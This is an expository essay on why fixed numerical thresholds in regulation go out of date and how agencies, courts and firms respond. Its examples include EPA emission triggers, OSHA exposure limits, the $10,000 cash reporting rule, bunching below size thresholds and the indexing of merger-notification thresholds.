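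Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the four dissenters on this point, agreed that 250 tons is absurdly low for carbon dioxide and that the Act needs an unwritten exception, but he disagreed about where to put it. The Act covers "any" source that could emit 250 tons of "any" air pollutant. The majority read its exception into the second "any", which excludes greenhouse gases. Breyer would have read it into the first, which would exclude small sources but still cover large ones.

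Breyer's argument rests on the purpose of the limit, which was to separate large sources from small ones. According to a 1977 Senate report, the programme suited new power stations and steel mills but would be unreasonable for the heating plant of a junior college. The bill's main sponsor told the Senate that it would not cover houses, dairies, farms or grocery stores. Breyer complained that the majority had turned the limit into a way of choosing between pollutants, so that a source could emit any amount of carbon dioxide without needing a permit for it.

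Scalia replied that the two exceptions "could scarcely be further apart". People can reasonably disagree about which substances "air pollutant" refers to in a given programme, but not about what 250 means.

Breyer explains better than the majority why Congress picked the number. But his exception establishes only that some sources are too small, not where the cutoff lies. The EPA would have set the cutoff, and it had already reserved the right to lower it from 100,000 tons to 50,000. An agency that may multiply a limit by 400 to make a programme workable could do the same for worse reasons. The majority's solution keeps the number intact but makes a much blunter adjustment elsewhere in the sentence. Officials who cannot change a number will look for a nearby word that they can read differently, and the result may fit the law's purpose less well than a new number would have.

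The outcome affected a smaller share of emissions than one might expect from the argument. The government told the Court that plants that need permits anyway account for about 83 percent of greenhouse-gas emissions from American stationary sources. The additional plants above the EPA's new threshold account for 3 percent. The Court voted seven to two to let the EPA keep requiring the first group to use the best available controls for greenhouse gases.

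Under the ruling, the EPA can still set some numbers itself. The Act does not specify how large an increase in emissions counts as "modifying" a plant, or how much of a pollutant a major plant must emit before it needs the best controls for that pollutant. The EPA has set both by regulation, pollutant by pollutant. The Court said the EPA could also set a minimum for requiring the best controls on greenhouse gases, as long as it justified the figure as a level below which emissions are trivial. The Tailoring Rule's 75,000 tons did not qualify because the EPA had not chosen it on that basis. So only Congress can change some of the numbers in the permit programme, but the EPA can change others if it gives proper reasons.

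Statutory numbers have, if anything, become harder for agencies to work around. The EPA lost in 2014 even though the Court still deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Court abandoned that form of deference in 2024.

### Workplace limits and the burden of proof

The second arrangement leaves the number to an agency. A 1970 act led to the creation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets and enforces safety rules for US workplaces. Congress wanted some protection in place quickly, so for two years it let the agency adopt existing standards without hearings or public comment. In 1971 OSHA adopted about 425 limits on the concentration of substances in workplace air.

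OSHA copied most of its chemical exposure limits from an existing list. *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014), an OSHA request for advice, traces about 400 of them to a 1968 list published by the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), a private organisation whose members work for government agencies and universities. The Labor Department had already imposed the list on government contractors. OSHA adopted the 1968 numbers, so later editions of the list did not change its limits.

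Congress did not expect them to last. It called it "essential that such standards be constantly improved and replaced" as knowledge grew. But once the two years were over, OSHA could change a limit only by a much harder route. It has to publish a proposal, invite comments and hold a hearing if anyone asks for one. It also has to show, with substantial evidence, that:

- workers face a significant risk of serious harm under the existing limit
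- the new limit would remove that risk or substantially reduce it
- the industries affected can meet it with technology that exists or that they can reasonably develop
- the cost would not threaten the existence or competitive structure of those industries

OSHA lowered its benzene limit from 10 parts per million to 1, on the grounds that benzene causes leukaemia and no level is known to be safe. In 1980 the Supreme Court threw out the new limit because OSHA had not first shown that 10 parts per million was dangerous. The Court reasoned that whoever proposes a change normally has to prove the case for it.

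That sounds fair, but it gives great weight to the starting number. The evidence about benzene at low concentrations was thin, and so the limit stayed at 10. If OSHA had happened to adopt 1 part per million in 1971, the burden would have been on whoever wanted to raise it, and the same thin evidence would have kept the limit at 1. (OSHA did the missing risk estimates and got its limit of 1 part per million in 1987.)

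The benzene case also produced a new number. To illustrate a significant risk, the Court said that a reasonable person might well take action if regular exposure to a vapour had a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing them. The Court said this was no "mathematical straitjacket", but OSHA has used one death per thousand workers, over a 45-year working life, as its benchmark ever since, much as other agencies adopted Mantel and Bryan's illustrative risk level for cancer.

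By 1988, OSHA had issued 24 standards for particular substances, about 1.4 a year. At that rate, working through the roughly 425 limits of 1971 would take about 300 years.

### The 1989 update

In June 1988 OSHA tried to revise the whole list at once. It chose substances from ACGIH's current edition, taking those for which the private limit was stricter than OSHA's and those for which OSHA had no limit. The final rule, issued in January 1989, set limits for 428 substances. It lowered 212 existing limits, added 164 for previously unregulated substances, and left 52 unchanged. OSHA had surveyed 5,700 firms and reviewed more than 2,000 studies, and it estimated that the rule would prevent 683 deaths a year.

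Industry groups sued, arguing that OSHA had too little evidence and had rushed the process. The AFL-CIO, the main American federation of trade unions, also sued, arguing that several limits were too weak and that four years was too long to give employers to comply. Together they challenged only 23 of the 428 limits, but in 1992 a federal appeals court struck down all 428.

Judge Fay (1992), in *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. OSHA*, accepted that OSHA could cover many substances in one rule and use a private list to choose them, but found that each limit needed its own justification and hardly any had one. OSHA had described studies and then announced a limit without explaining how the studies supported it. For bismuth telluride, a compound used in electronics, the limit apparently rested on a single study that had found almost no effects in animals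 at several times the permitted concentration. For aluminium welding fumes, OSHA cited no studies at all.

Other limits were too loose by the agency's own estimates. At its new limits, it expected 3.7 extra deaths per thousand workers from carbon tetrachloride and 40 from vinyl bromide. Its only explanation was that it had not had time to analyse these limits in detail.

OSHA had also applied safety factors of varying size, and said that health experts had been using such factors for years. Fay wanted to know how the agency had chosen the factor for each substance, and it could not rely on general custom to justify those choices.

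The finding that employers could afford the limits had a similar weakness. The new limit for perchloroethylene, a solvent used by dry cleaners, was 25 parts per million. To check that dry cleaners could afford to comply, OSHA compared the cost with the sales and profits of the entire "personal services" sector, which also includes barbers, funeral homes and photography studios. The industry claimed that the burden on dry cleaners was more than ten times OSHA's estimate.

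OSHA replied that it could never keep up with new chemicals if it had to analyse each one in full. Fay could "easily believe" that the agency could not fully analyse 428 substances in the time it had allowed itself, and he accepted that a combined rule might well be the only practical way to revise the limits. If so, he wrote, OSHA would have to ask Congress to change the Act.

The court was largely right about the evidence for individual limits. A rule that leaves a risk of 40 deaths per thousand without discussing whether employers could lower it is hard to defend, and so is a limit with no studies to support it. The remedy is much harder to justify. Striking down the rule brought back the 1971 limits, which OSHA had adopted without making any of these findings, and left 164 substances with no federal limit. US courts sometimes leave a rule in force while the agency writes a better justification,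 which would have kept the new limits in place while OSHA revised its explanations.

The unions ended up worse off than if nobody had sued. They had argued that dry cleaners could perhaps meet a limit of 10 parts per million of perchloroethylene, while the industry insisted that even 25 was unachievable, though it conceded that workplaces with newer machines averaged 23.2. After the ruling, the limit went back to 100.

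### After the ruling

In 1995 the agency started again on a smaller scale. With the government's occupational health institute, it chose 60 priority substances, then narrowed the list to 20 and finally to seven for detailed study. The work took several years and produced no new limits. According to OSHA, one reason was the resources it would have needed to assess feasibility and cost for some of the seven. Exposure to others, such as carbon disulfide, had fallen substantially since 1989, and in some cases industry had voluntarily reduced it to safe levels.

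An outdated limit therefore doesn't always mean outdated working conditions, because many employers follow newer advice or buy better equipment. The old limit matters most to workers whose employers do only what the law requires, and we can't work out how many such workers there are by counting unrevised limits.

By 2014 OSHA had limits for about 470 substances, while the EPA's records showed 7,674 chemicals that at least one site made or imported in quantities of 25,000 pounds or more. OSHA wrote that workers were covered by essentially the same limits as forty years earlier, and that many of those limits no longer looked protective enough. The 1971 limits are still the law for most of the substances they cover. OSHA has replaced them only one substance at a time, as it did for crystalline silica in 2016 and beryllium in 2017.

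ACGIH, meanwhile, revises its list every year. Unlike OSHA, it does not have to prove that employers can afford a limit or defend the limit in court, because its limits are not binding. The list's introduction warns that the basis for the limits differs from substance to substance. Some protect against illness, and others only against irritation or nuisance. About 90 percent of the limits in OSHA's 1989 rule were identical to ACGIH's, and part of the case against OSHA was that it had adopted them without checking whether they met the tests in its statute.

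Still, the private list shows that experts can regularly reconsider the science behind hundreds of limits at modest cost. OSHA takes years because it must also prove, industry by industry, that a limit is both necessary and affordable. Some of that work is worth doing, since a legal limit, unlike a recommendation, can close a factory. But OSHA did none of it for the 1971 limits, which could also close a factory.

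### Does procedure slow rulemaking in general?

In 1992 the law professor Thomas McGarity generalized from cases like this one, arguing that American rulemaking had "ossified". In his account, courts demanded ever more detailed reasons, while presidents and Congress kept adding analyses that agencies had to complete before issuing a rule. Each rule became so expensive that agencies issued fewer, avoided reopening old ones and turned to informal guidance, which is easier to issue but is not binding.

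The theory implies that agencies became slower and less productive as the procedures accumulated. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested this in 2012 on rules the US Department of the Interior issued between 1950 and 1990. They found only mixed and fairly weak evidence of ossification. The department kept issuing large numbers of rules reasonably quickly.

This is good evidence against the broad claim that procedure has nearly halted rulemaking, but weaker evidence about whether procedure keeps old numbers in place. A count of finished rules leaves out those an agency abandons, like the limits for OSHA's seven substances, and those it never begins. The Interior Department also issues many routine rules, such as annual hunting seasons, that few companies would pay lawyers to fight. OSHA, by contrast, works under stricter procedures than most agencies, and its opponents have a lot of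 money at stake.

OSHA's record partly supports McGarity. The agency says that since 1992 it has "generally pursued a conservative course" in meeting the courts' demands, and that the resulting analysis takes resources and makes it harder to address the worst risks first. It had issued 24 standards for particular substances by 1988, and by 2014 had comprehensive standards for only about 30. But over the same period its responsibilities grew without a matching increase in resources, and administrations differed in how much they wanted to regulate, so it is unclear how much of the slowdown would have happened under lighter procedures.

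The two positions can be reconciled. Procedure does little to slow a rule that raises no strong objections and needs only one set of findings. But it can stop a revision of hundreds of separate numbers when each needs its own proof and affects somebody with a reason to sue, so a long list of limits is among the hardest things to update.

### Who comes to depend on a number

Even without these legal obstacles, a number becomes harder to change as other rules and business decisions come to depend on it. Besides construction permits, the Clean Air Act uses 100 tons as the trigger for permits in areas with polluted air, for stricter monitoring, and for the operating permits that 6.1 million sources would have needed. These three requirements all depend on one general definition of a "major" source. A legislator who raised the figure in that definition to help small firms with their operating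 permits would also loosen the rules for polluted cities, perhaps without meaning to.

Agreement that a number is out of date does little to get it changed. When OSHA held a public meeting about its 20 priority substances in 1996, almost everyone from industry and labour agreed that the limits needed updating, but no group fully supported the agency's plan for doing it. In 2011 the US Chamber of Commerce, which usually opposes new regulation, wrote in favour of an update, and in a survey the following year industrial hygienists named it as their top policy priority. Each of these groups wants new limits but has its own view of what they should be, so the old limits, which need no one's agreement, stay in force.

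The expectation that a number will last makes this worse. If OSHA could easily revisit the perchloroethylene limit in five years, the unions might settle for 25 parts per million now and ask for 10 later. When the next chance may be decades away, both sides have more reason to hold out for the number they want and to sue if they don't get it.

Companies also adapt to a trigger once it exists. The 1977 amendments spared plants already operating, which need a construction permit only if a later modification increases their emissions. A new competitor has to pay for the permit and the best available controls from the start. The owner of an old plant therefore has good reason to defend the 100-ton limit, since it adds to a rival's costs.

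## How a fixed number drifts and how people respond to it

In the United States, a bank has to tell the Treasury whenever a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in one day. The Treasury set that figure in a 1972 regulation. In the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, Congress had only told the department to require reports that would be highly useful to investigators. The Treasury can therefore change the figure without a new law, and it doesn't have to prove a significant risk first, so it faces neither of the obstacles that stopped the EPA and OSHA. It has still left the figure unchanged for more than fifty years, while inflation has cut the figure's real value by more than 85 percent.

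### What inflation does to a dollar limit

The calculation takes one line:

real threshold = nominal threshold ÷ price growth

The nominal threshold is the figure in the rule. Price growth is today's price level divided by the price level in the year the rule began. US consumer prices in 2023 were about 7.29 times as high as in 1972, so

$10,000 ÷ 7.29 ≈ $1,372 in 1972 money

To keep its 1972 value, the $10,000 threshold for currency transaction reports would have had to rise to about $72,880 by 2023, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Three more years of inflation at around 3 percent would bring that figure close to $80,000. Because the threshold stayed at $10,000, by 2023 it was worth only about $1,372 in 1972 dollars. A Treasury official who had proposed a threshold that low in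 1972 would have had to defend it against the banks, but inflation lowered the real threshold without anyone having to propose it.

The adjusted value of the $10,000 figure depends on the starting year. The American Bankers Association (2024) dates the figure back eighty years, to a forerunner of the present rule, and puts its adjusted value at nearly $170,000. But it also says the original purpose was to find transactions out of keeping with a customer's normal business. The present rule covers ordinary transactions too, so 1972 is the fairer starting point.

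Banks and other businesses filed 12.9 million of these reports in the 2002 fiscal year and 20.9 million in 2023. Inflation is an obvious suspect, and a rough calculation shows how much it could explain. GAO found that a $20,000 threshold would have eliminated 65 percent of the 2023 reports, and that an inflation-adjusted one would have eliminated at least 90 percent. Both results fit a simple curve:

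N(x) ∝ x^(−1.5)

Here N(x) is the number of reportable transactions larger than x dollars. Doubling x multiplies N by 2^(−1.5), or 0.35, which is the 65 percent cut. Multiplying x by 7.29 cuts N by 95 percent. If cash transactions grow in step with prices, the same curve implies that, with a fixed threshold, each 1 percent of inflation adds about 1.5 percent to the number of reports.

Prices rose by 69 percent between 2002 and 2023, so inflation alone should have raised the number of reports to about 28 million. It reached only 20.9 million, so something must have offset part of the increase. The most likely cause is that people now pay for more things by card, which GAO mentions as a reason why reports may have fallen in 2020. If cash use keeps falling, the number of reports could stop growing even as inflation keeps lowering the threshold's real value. A steady number of reports would then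 be poor evidence that the threshold still works as intended.

### Whether a low number is a mistake

Investigators open few of the reports. Banks and others filed more than 167 million from 2014 to 2023, and by the end of 2023 law enforcement agencies had accessed about 5.4 percent of them through the main government portal. When GAO also counted access through the biggest users' internal systems, it found that agencies accessed less than 3 percent of the decade's reports during 2023. Both figures are inexact measures of use, because a bulk download counts as access to reports that nobody reads, and an investigator can see some details in search results without opening a report.

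The cost is also uncertain. GAO calculated an average of $3.40 per report from the Treasury's estimates, while several banks gave figures between $10 and $81. For 20.9 million reports, the total could be anywhere from $71 million to $1.7 billion a year.

The police and other investigators nevertheless want to keep the current threshold. In GAO's survey, an estimated 96 percent of agencies with direct access had used the reports in the previous three years, and 76 percent thought a higher threshold would make it harder for them to fight crime. About half thought a lower one would help them. They mostly search the reports for the names of people they are already investigating, to find unknown bank accounts or associates. These searches can be useful even if nobody opens most of the reports, so a low rate of access doesn't show that the reports are a waste.

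It matters whether investigators could get the information elsewhere. Banks also have to report transactions that look suspicious, and an estimated 64 percent of agencies said they could have worked about as efficiently with those reports alone. The cash reports also rarely start a case. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the only agency with good records on this, traced about 35 cases a year to them.

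The amount of cash in a report is a poor predictor of whether an agency will access it, which is GAO's most useful finding for choosing a threshold. In 2023 agencies accessed 3.4 percent of the reports above $50,000 and 2.2 percent of those below. The type of business that files matters more. Agencies accessed 9.8 percent of reports from money services businesses, such as cheque cashers and money transmitters, but 2.7 percent of those from banks. They accessed less than 2 percent of reports about grocery shops and petrol stations, which are among the most common. More than half of the reports that agencies accessed were for $20,000 or less, so even doubling the threshold would remove many of the reports they now look at. Exempting the routine takings of established shops would probably remove fewer of these. The IRS investigators, who firmly oppose a higher threshold, told GAO that they would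 support such exemptions.

### Attempts to change it

The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which collects the reports, studied a higher threshold in 2004 and asked users about one in 2019, but neither led to a change. Congress then ordered the Treasury to review the threshold by January 2022. As of July 2024, the department had not published its findings, and officials blamed competing priorities.

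In January 2026 a House committee voted 30 to 24 for a bill to raise the threshold to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years. The bill has been waiting on the House calendar since March (FastDemocracy, *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act*, 2025). A Senate bill, the *STREAMLINE Act* (U.S. Congress), has the same figure. The House sponsor objects that the present threshold catches used-car purchases and small firms' cash deposits, and expects the change to reduce the burden on banks by 60 to 80 percent (Office of Rep. Barry Loudermilk, *Rep. Loudermilk on Committee Advancing Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act*, 2026). Based on the curve above, the number of reports would fall by 81 percent. Yet $30,000 is worth about $4,100 in 1972 money, so the new threshold would still be less than half the original in real terms.

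Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers in September 2026 that the department may raise the thresholds itself and take into account how long a bank has known its customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). But FinCEN has tightened reporting in parts of Texas and New Mexico, where an order requires certain money services businesses to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more, according to Blankenship's *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (2026).

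Attempts to lower a national threshold can also fail. In 2026 FinCEN withdrew a six-year-old proposal to collect details on much smaller transfers across the US border, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*.

### The $100 million line for investment managers

Almost everyone who wants to update the cash report's threshold would adjust it for consumer prices, but another disclosure rule from the same decade shows that other measures are possible. In 1975 Congress required investment managers who control at least $100 million of listed US shares and similar securities to disclose their holdings, which they now do every quarter. The rule covered about 300 managers at the time and more than 5,000 by 2018.

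In July 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, proposed raising the threshold to $3.5 billion. Consumer prices had risen to about 4.8 times their 1975 level, which would have justified only $480 million. The SEC instead used the total value of the US stock market, which had grown more than thirtyfold. Adjusting for consumer prices keeps the threshold's purchasing power constant, while adjusting for the market keeps it at the same share of the market. The market adjustment fits Congress's purpose better, because Congress wanted to see how large institutions affect the market.

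The new threshold would have exempted about 4,500 managers, nearly nine in ten, while still covering more than 90 percent of the money. Opponents replied that the small managers' holdings are worth disclosing for reasons other than size. Allison Herren Lee, the commissioner who voted against the proposal, pointed out that the public would no longer see about $2.3 trillion in investments. Listed companies use the reports to find out who owns them, and a fund with $1 billion can be one of the most important shareholders in a small company. The SEC estimated that each manager would save $15,000 to $30,000 a year, which is at most 0.03 percent of a $100 million portfolio.

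The SEC's authority to raise the threshold was also in doubt. The statute lets the agency lower the $100 million figure to as little as $10 million but does not mention raising it, so the SEC had to rely on a general power to grant exemptions. Nearly all the public comments opposed the plan, and the SEC dropped it.

The best argument for leaving both disclosure numbers low is that the burden and value of a report can also change. In 1978, a paper list of shareholdings was tedious to compile and hard to compare with others. Software now compiles these lists, and anyone can search thousands of them in seconds. A regulator starting afresh might well choose a lower real threshold than Congress chose in 1975. But someone should then make that argument and pick the number it supports, because inflation will keep lowering the real threshold past that level.

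### Policy drift

In *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004), the political scientist Jacob Hacker described how American social programmes had kept their formal rules while protecting families from a shrinking share of the risks they faced. Employers were cutting health and pension benefits and jobs were becoming less secure, but Congress did not extend the programmes to fill the gap. Hacker called this *policy drift*, meaning that a policy's effects change because circumstances change, while the policy itself stays the same.

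Hacker argued that drift can reflect power as well as neglect. Changing a US law means getting a bill through committees and both chambers and past the president. People who like the way a law's effects are already changing need only one of those steps to fail, and never have to defend the result in public. The standard example is the federal minimum wage, which reached $7.25 an hour in July 2009. Congress had still not raised it by 2025, when prices were about 50 percent higher, so its value had fallen to about $4.80 in 2009 money. Employers who wanted a lower minimum wage could not have got Congress to vote for one, but they got a lower one in real terms by opposing increases.

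Inflation lowers the real value of a fixed reporting threshold, so the threshold covers more people. This benefits those who want the information and leaves the banks to push for a change in the rule. That helps explain why the banks, despite their strong lobby, have failed for decades to get the threshold raised, even though the Treasury could raise it on its own. The IRS investigators who object most strongly to a higher threshold also work for the Treasury. Growth in the computing power used for training likewise makes a fixed AI threshold cover more models.

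In later work with Paul Pierson and Kathleen Thelen, Hacker reserved the term "drift" for cases where people could have updated a policy and others stopped them. This restriction is sensible but hard to apply. The failed investment-manager proposal clearly qualifies, since it had identifiable opponents who won. The cash report is less clear. The police have defended the number for years, but a department that misses a deadline because it is busy produces the same result as one that is protecting its investigators. The coverage of a fixed number drifts in either case, but the remedy depends on why the number wasn't updated. Busy officials need an automatic adjustment or a deadline, while determined opponents will fight over that as well.

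### Staying just under the line

People also change their behaviour to avoid crossing a threshold. A customer with $18,000 in cash can deposit $9,000 today and $9,000 tomorrow. Splitting transactions to avoid the report is called structuring, and it is a federal crime even if the money comes from a legal source. Since 1987 banks have had to add up each customer's transactions over the day, and since the 1990s they have had to report suspected structuring. They reported more than 900,000 suspected instances a year from 2019 to 2023.

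Most of the agencies that GAO interviewed said that criminals know about the report, and that their efforts to avoid it make them easier to catch. An old, well-known threshold helps investigators, and officials at Homeland Security Investigations warned that raising it could make it harder to prove that a suspect knew what it was. But banks told GAO that some customers split a transaction simply because they don't like giving personal details, and the bank then files a more intrusive report on them.

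Most ways of staying under a threshold are legal. A company can decide not to hire a fiftieth employee, for example. When many companies do this, unusually many firms end up just below the threshold, which economists call *bunching*. They can infer from its size how much the firms think it would cost them to cross.

Suppose a country with no size-based rule would have 100 firms at each size from 45 to 60 employees. A law then imposes new duties on firms with 50 or more employees. Afterwards, 600 firms have 49 employees, none have 50 to 54, and 100 still have each size from 55 up. The 500 extra firms at 49 must be the ones that would otherwise have had 50 to 54 employees. If each additional employee would have added €4,000 a year to profit, a firm that stops at 49 instead of growing to 54 gives up €20,000 a year. Its owner must expect the duties to cost at least that much. A firm that would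 have had 55 employees would lose €24,000 by stopping at 49, and it chooses to grow past the threshold. So the duties cost between €20,000 and €24,000 a year.

The method is useful because researchers don't have to ask the owners, who have good reason to exaggerate. Its weakness is that researchers can't observe the country without the rule, so they have to assume what the distribution of firm sizes would have looked like, usually by drawing a smooth curve through the sizes far from the threshold.

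### French firms at 50 employees

Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen applied this reasoning to France in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016). A French firm that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff, and follow a more expensive procedure for large redundancies. They used official data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found more than twice as many manufacturers with 49 employees as with 50.

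The study used the gap to estimate what the rules cost, with a model in which better managers run larger firms. Without the rules, the number of firms in the model falls smoothly as size increases. A one-off cost of crossing the line would produce a crowd at 49 employees and a gap above it, but firms far above the line would be as large as before. A cost for every employee would also make those larger firms smaller, because each worker becomes more expensive. The French data show the second pattern. The study estimates that the rules cost a firm as much as a 2.3 percent tax on its whole wage bill.

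For a firm with 50 employees, that is a little more than one extra salary, which seems plausible. The study's estimate for the whole economy is less certain. It puts the loss at 3.4 percent of GDP if wages can't easily fall, mostly because some workers then lose their jobs, and at 1.3 percent if wages can fall freely. Most of the 3.4 percent therefore comes from an assumption about wages, not from the cluster of firms with 49 employees. The method also measures only what the rules cost the firm, since the distribution of firm sizes doesn't show what a works council is worth to the people it represents.

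Some of the firms that report just under 50 employees may actually have more. *L'impact des seuils de 10, 20 et 50 salariés* (Nila Ceci-Renaud and Paul-Antoine Chevalier, 2010) found a much clearer drop in the number of firms at 50 employees in companies' tax returns than in the payroll records that employers file for social security. The two sources count employees differently, and a firm with 51 workers may prefer the count that gives 49. If so, the threshold has kept fewer firms small than the tax data suggest, but it has also let some firms escape their duties. A lawmaker would want to know whether firms are staying small or escaping their duties, because lighter duties would address the first problem and better inspection the second.

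### US companies at $75 million

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required listed American companies to assess their internal financial controls and have an auditor check the assessment. The SEC first applied this requirement to companies whose outside shareholders held at least $75 million of stock. It repeatedly postponed the deadline for smaller companies, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted them from the auditor's check.

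A company has less control over its share price than over its hiring, but it has other ways to keep the total down. In *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (2009), Feng Gao, Joanna Shuang Wu and Jerold Zimmerman compared companies below the line with larger companies, and with how the same companies behaved before the Act. The exempt companies invested less, paid out more cash to shareholders, reduced the number of shares held by outsiders, published more bad news and reported lower earnings. The exemption was meant to help these companies, but some of the steps they took to keep it harmed their business.

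In *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (2024), Michael Ewens, Kairong Xiao and Ting Xu later measured how companies clustered just below several such thresholds from 1992 to 2012. From this clustering, they estimated that the disclosure and governance rules together cost the median listed company 4.1 percent of its market value. They also found that these costs explain only a small part of the large fall in the number of listed American companies since the 1990s, although they are often blamed for it.

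Bunching also makes it harder to compare companies on either side of a threshold. Peter Iliev wanted to measure the effect of the audit rule by comparing companies just above $75 million with those just below. But by 2004, when the rule took effect, some companies were below the threshold on purpose, so the comparison was no longer fair. Iliev instead sorted companies by their value in 2002, before they had a reason to move, and found that the rule had reduced the market value of small companies.

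Drift can also increase bunching. Rising prices don't affect a limit of 50 employees, but a limit of $75 million in shares becomes easier to reach as share prices rise. Each year, more small companies therefore have to choose between paying for the auditor's check and holding their value down. In 2020, the SEC relieved much of this pressure by exempting most companies with less than $100 million in annual revenue from the check.

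### Leaving a regime after entering it

A firm that has crossed a threshold may later fall back below it, and lawmakers have to decide whether its duties then end. France has eased the rules for employers. Since 2020, the duties attached to several of its size thresholds have begun only after a firm has stayed above the threshold for five years in a row, and they end after a single year below it. The United States spent three decades arguing over the opposite approach for toxic air pollution, in which duties continue after emissions fall below the threshold.

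In the two decades to 1990, the EPA set standards for only seven toxic air pollutants (Wichers, Cooke and colleagues, 1992, *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the New Clean Air Act*). Congress then listed 189 pollutants itself and told the agency to require the "maximum achievable" controls. The strict rules apply to a "major source", a plant that emits, or could emit, 10 tons a year of any one listed pollutant or 25 tons of all of them together. Ten tons of mercury is far more dangerous than ten tons of a mild solvent, and the Act lets the EPA set a lower figure for especially dangerous substances. The EPA cannot raise the figure, just as the SEC cannot raise its $100 million threshold.

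The Act doesn't specify what happens when a major source cuts its emissions below the limits. In a 1995 memo, the EPA said that a plant that is major on the first day it must comply with a standard stays under that standard permanently, a policy known as "once in, always in".

A plant that emits 40 tons of a solvent a year might have to install equipment that removes 95 percent, leaving 2 tons. If that cut made the plant count as small, the strict rules would no longer apply, and its owner could accept a permit limit of 9.9 tons, run the equipment less and emit almost five times as much. The EPA's memo prevented this, but it also removed a reason to cut emissions. A plant that went from 12 tons to 3 by switching to a safer solvent would still have the monitoring and paperwork of a major source.

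Each policy encourages a different kind of avoidance. Under "once in, always in", getting below the line helps an owner only if it happens before the first deadline. If plants may leave at any time, owners always have a reason to get below 10 tons, but no reason to go much further. Which policy leads to lower emissions depends on how many plants would cut back their controls and how many would find new ways to get under the line. The EPA looked at plants that had already changed status and expected most to keep their equipment running. Environmental groups replied that nothing would require them to do so without the strict standard.

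The government has changed its mind several times. The EPA proposed to end the policy in 2007 but never finished the rule. In January 2018 it withdrew the 1995 memo, arguing that the Act defines a major source by what it emits and sets no time limit on becoming a small one, and in 2020 it made that position a regulation. In September 2024, under a new administration, it restored part of the old policy by requiring certain plants to keep to the strict standards permanently if the standards covered any of seven pollutants that persist in the environment and build up in living things, such as mercury.

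Congress cancelled the 2024 rule in June 2025 under the Congressional Review Act, which lets it overturn recent regulations by simple majority. The Act also bars the agency from issuing a rule that is "substantially the same" unless a new law authorises it. The 2020 regulation therefore applies to all major sources again, and a plant can leave the strict regime at any time by accepting enforceable limits below the 10- and 25-ton thresholds, which have not changed since 1990.

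## Revision by formula: indexation and relative thresholds

A lawmaker who expects a number to go out of date can include in the original rule a formula for updating it. *Indexation* changes the number in proportion to a published series, such as prices or national income. A *relative threshold* covers everyone above a certain position in a distribution, such as the top 2.5 percent, so its value changes with the distribution. The United States has indexed its threshold for reporting company mergers since 2005 and has used a relative threshold for lead in children's blood since 2012.

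### Merger notification

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, then wait, usually for 30 days, before completing it. The Act originally applied to deals worth more than $15 million. Congress left that figure alone until 2000, when it raised it to $50 million. Consumer prices had roughly tripled in the meantime, so the new figure slightly more than restored the old one's value. Congress also told the FTC to adjust the threshold every year from 2005 in line with gross national product (GNP), the total income of a country's residents:

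threshold = $50 million × (GNP in the latest fiscal year ÷ GNP in fiscal year 2003)

The ratio was about 2.528 for 2025, which gives $126.4 million, and about 2.678 for 2026, which gives $133.9 million. Morrison Foerster (2026), a law firm, puts the increase at 5.93 percent. The FTC calculates from the 2003 base each time, so a rounding error in one year doesn't carry over into the next.

The 2026 figure applies to deals that close on or after 17 February, according to Foley & Lardner's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Reporting Threshold Increases by $7.5 Million After Latest Yearly Adjustment* (2026). Two companies that agreed to a $130 million merger in December therefore had to notify the government if they wanted to close in January, but not if they waited until late February.

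The same ratio applies to the Act's other dollar figures. A deal worth between $133.9 million and $535.5 million generally needs a filing only when the larger company's sales or assets reach $267.8 million and the smaller company's reach $26.8 million (Hughes Hubbard, 2026). The last three figures began as $200 million, $100 million and $10 million. Because all the figures rise together, they keep the proportions Congress chose in 2000.

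If the threshold had stayed at $50 million, it would now cover deals that are as large in relation to the economy as an $18.7 million deal was in 2003. But GNP is only one of the series that Congress could have chosen:

| How the $50 million changes from fiscal year 2003 | Approximate threshold for 2026 |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | $50 million |
| Consumer prices | $87 million |
| GNP (the actual rule) | $134 million |
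| Share prices of large US companies | $325 million |

As with the $100 million line for investment managers, the right series for indexing depends on what Congress wanted to hold constant. Indexing to GNP keeps the threshold the same size relative to the economy, while share prices most closely track what companies cost to buy. Share prices have risen much faster than GNP, so a company that would have sold for $40 million in 2003 may well sell for more than $134 million today without being any more important in its market. The indexed threshold has therefore probably drifted too, though far less than a fixed one would have.

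GNP also falls in recessions, and the threshold falls with it. It went down from $65.2 million to $63.4 million in 2010, and from $94 million to $92 million in 2021. Because the pandemic had reduced national income, a $93 million merger that needed no notice in 2020 would have needed it a year later.

Neither series measures harm to competition. If the only two kidney dialysis clinics in a town merge, patients have nowhere else to go, however small the deal is compared with the American economy. In *Stealth Consolidation* (2019), the economist Thomas Wollmann studied mergers after Congress raised the threshold to $50 million. Among the deals that no longer required notice, investigations fell almost to zero and mergers between direct competitors became more common. The government may still challenge a small merger, but it has to find out about it first. Wollmann studied one large increase,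 and the yearly adjustments are much smaller, but his findings show that some harmful mergers were below the threshold from the start, and indexation has kept them there.

### From a level of concern to a percentile

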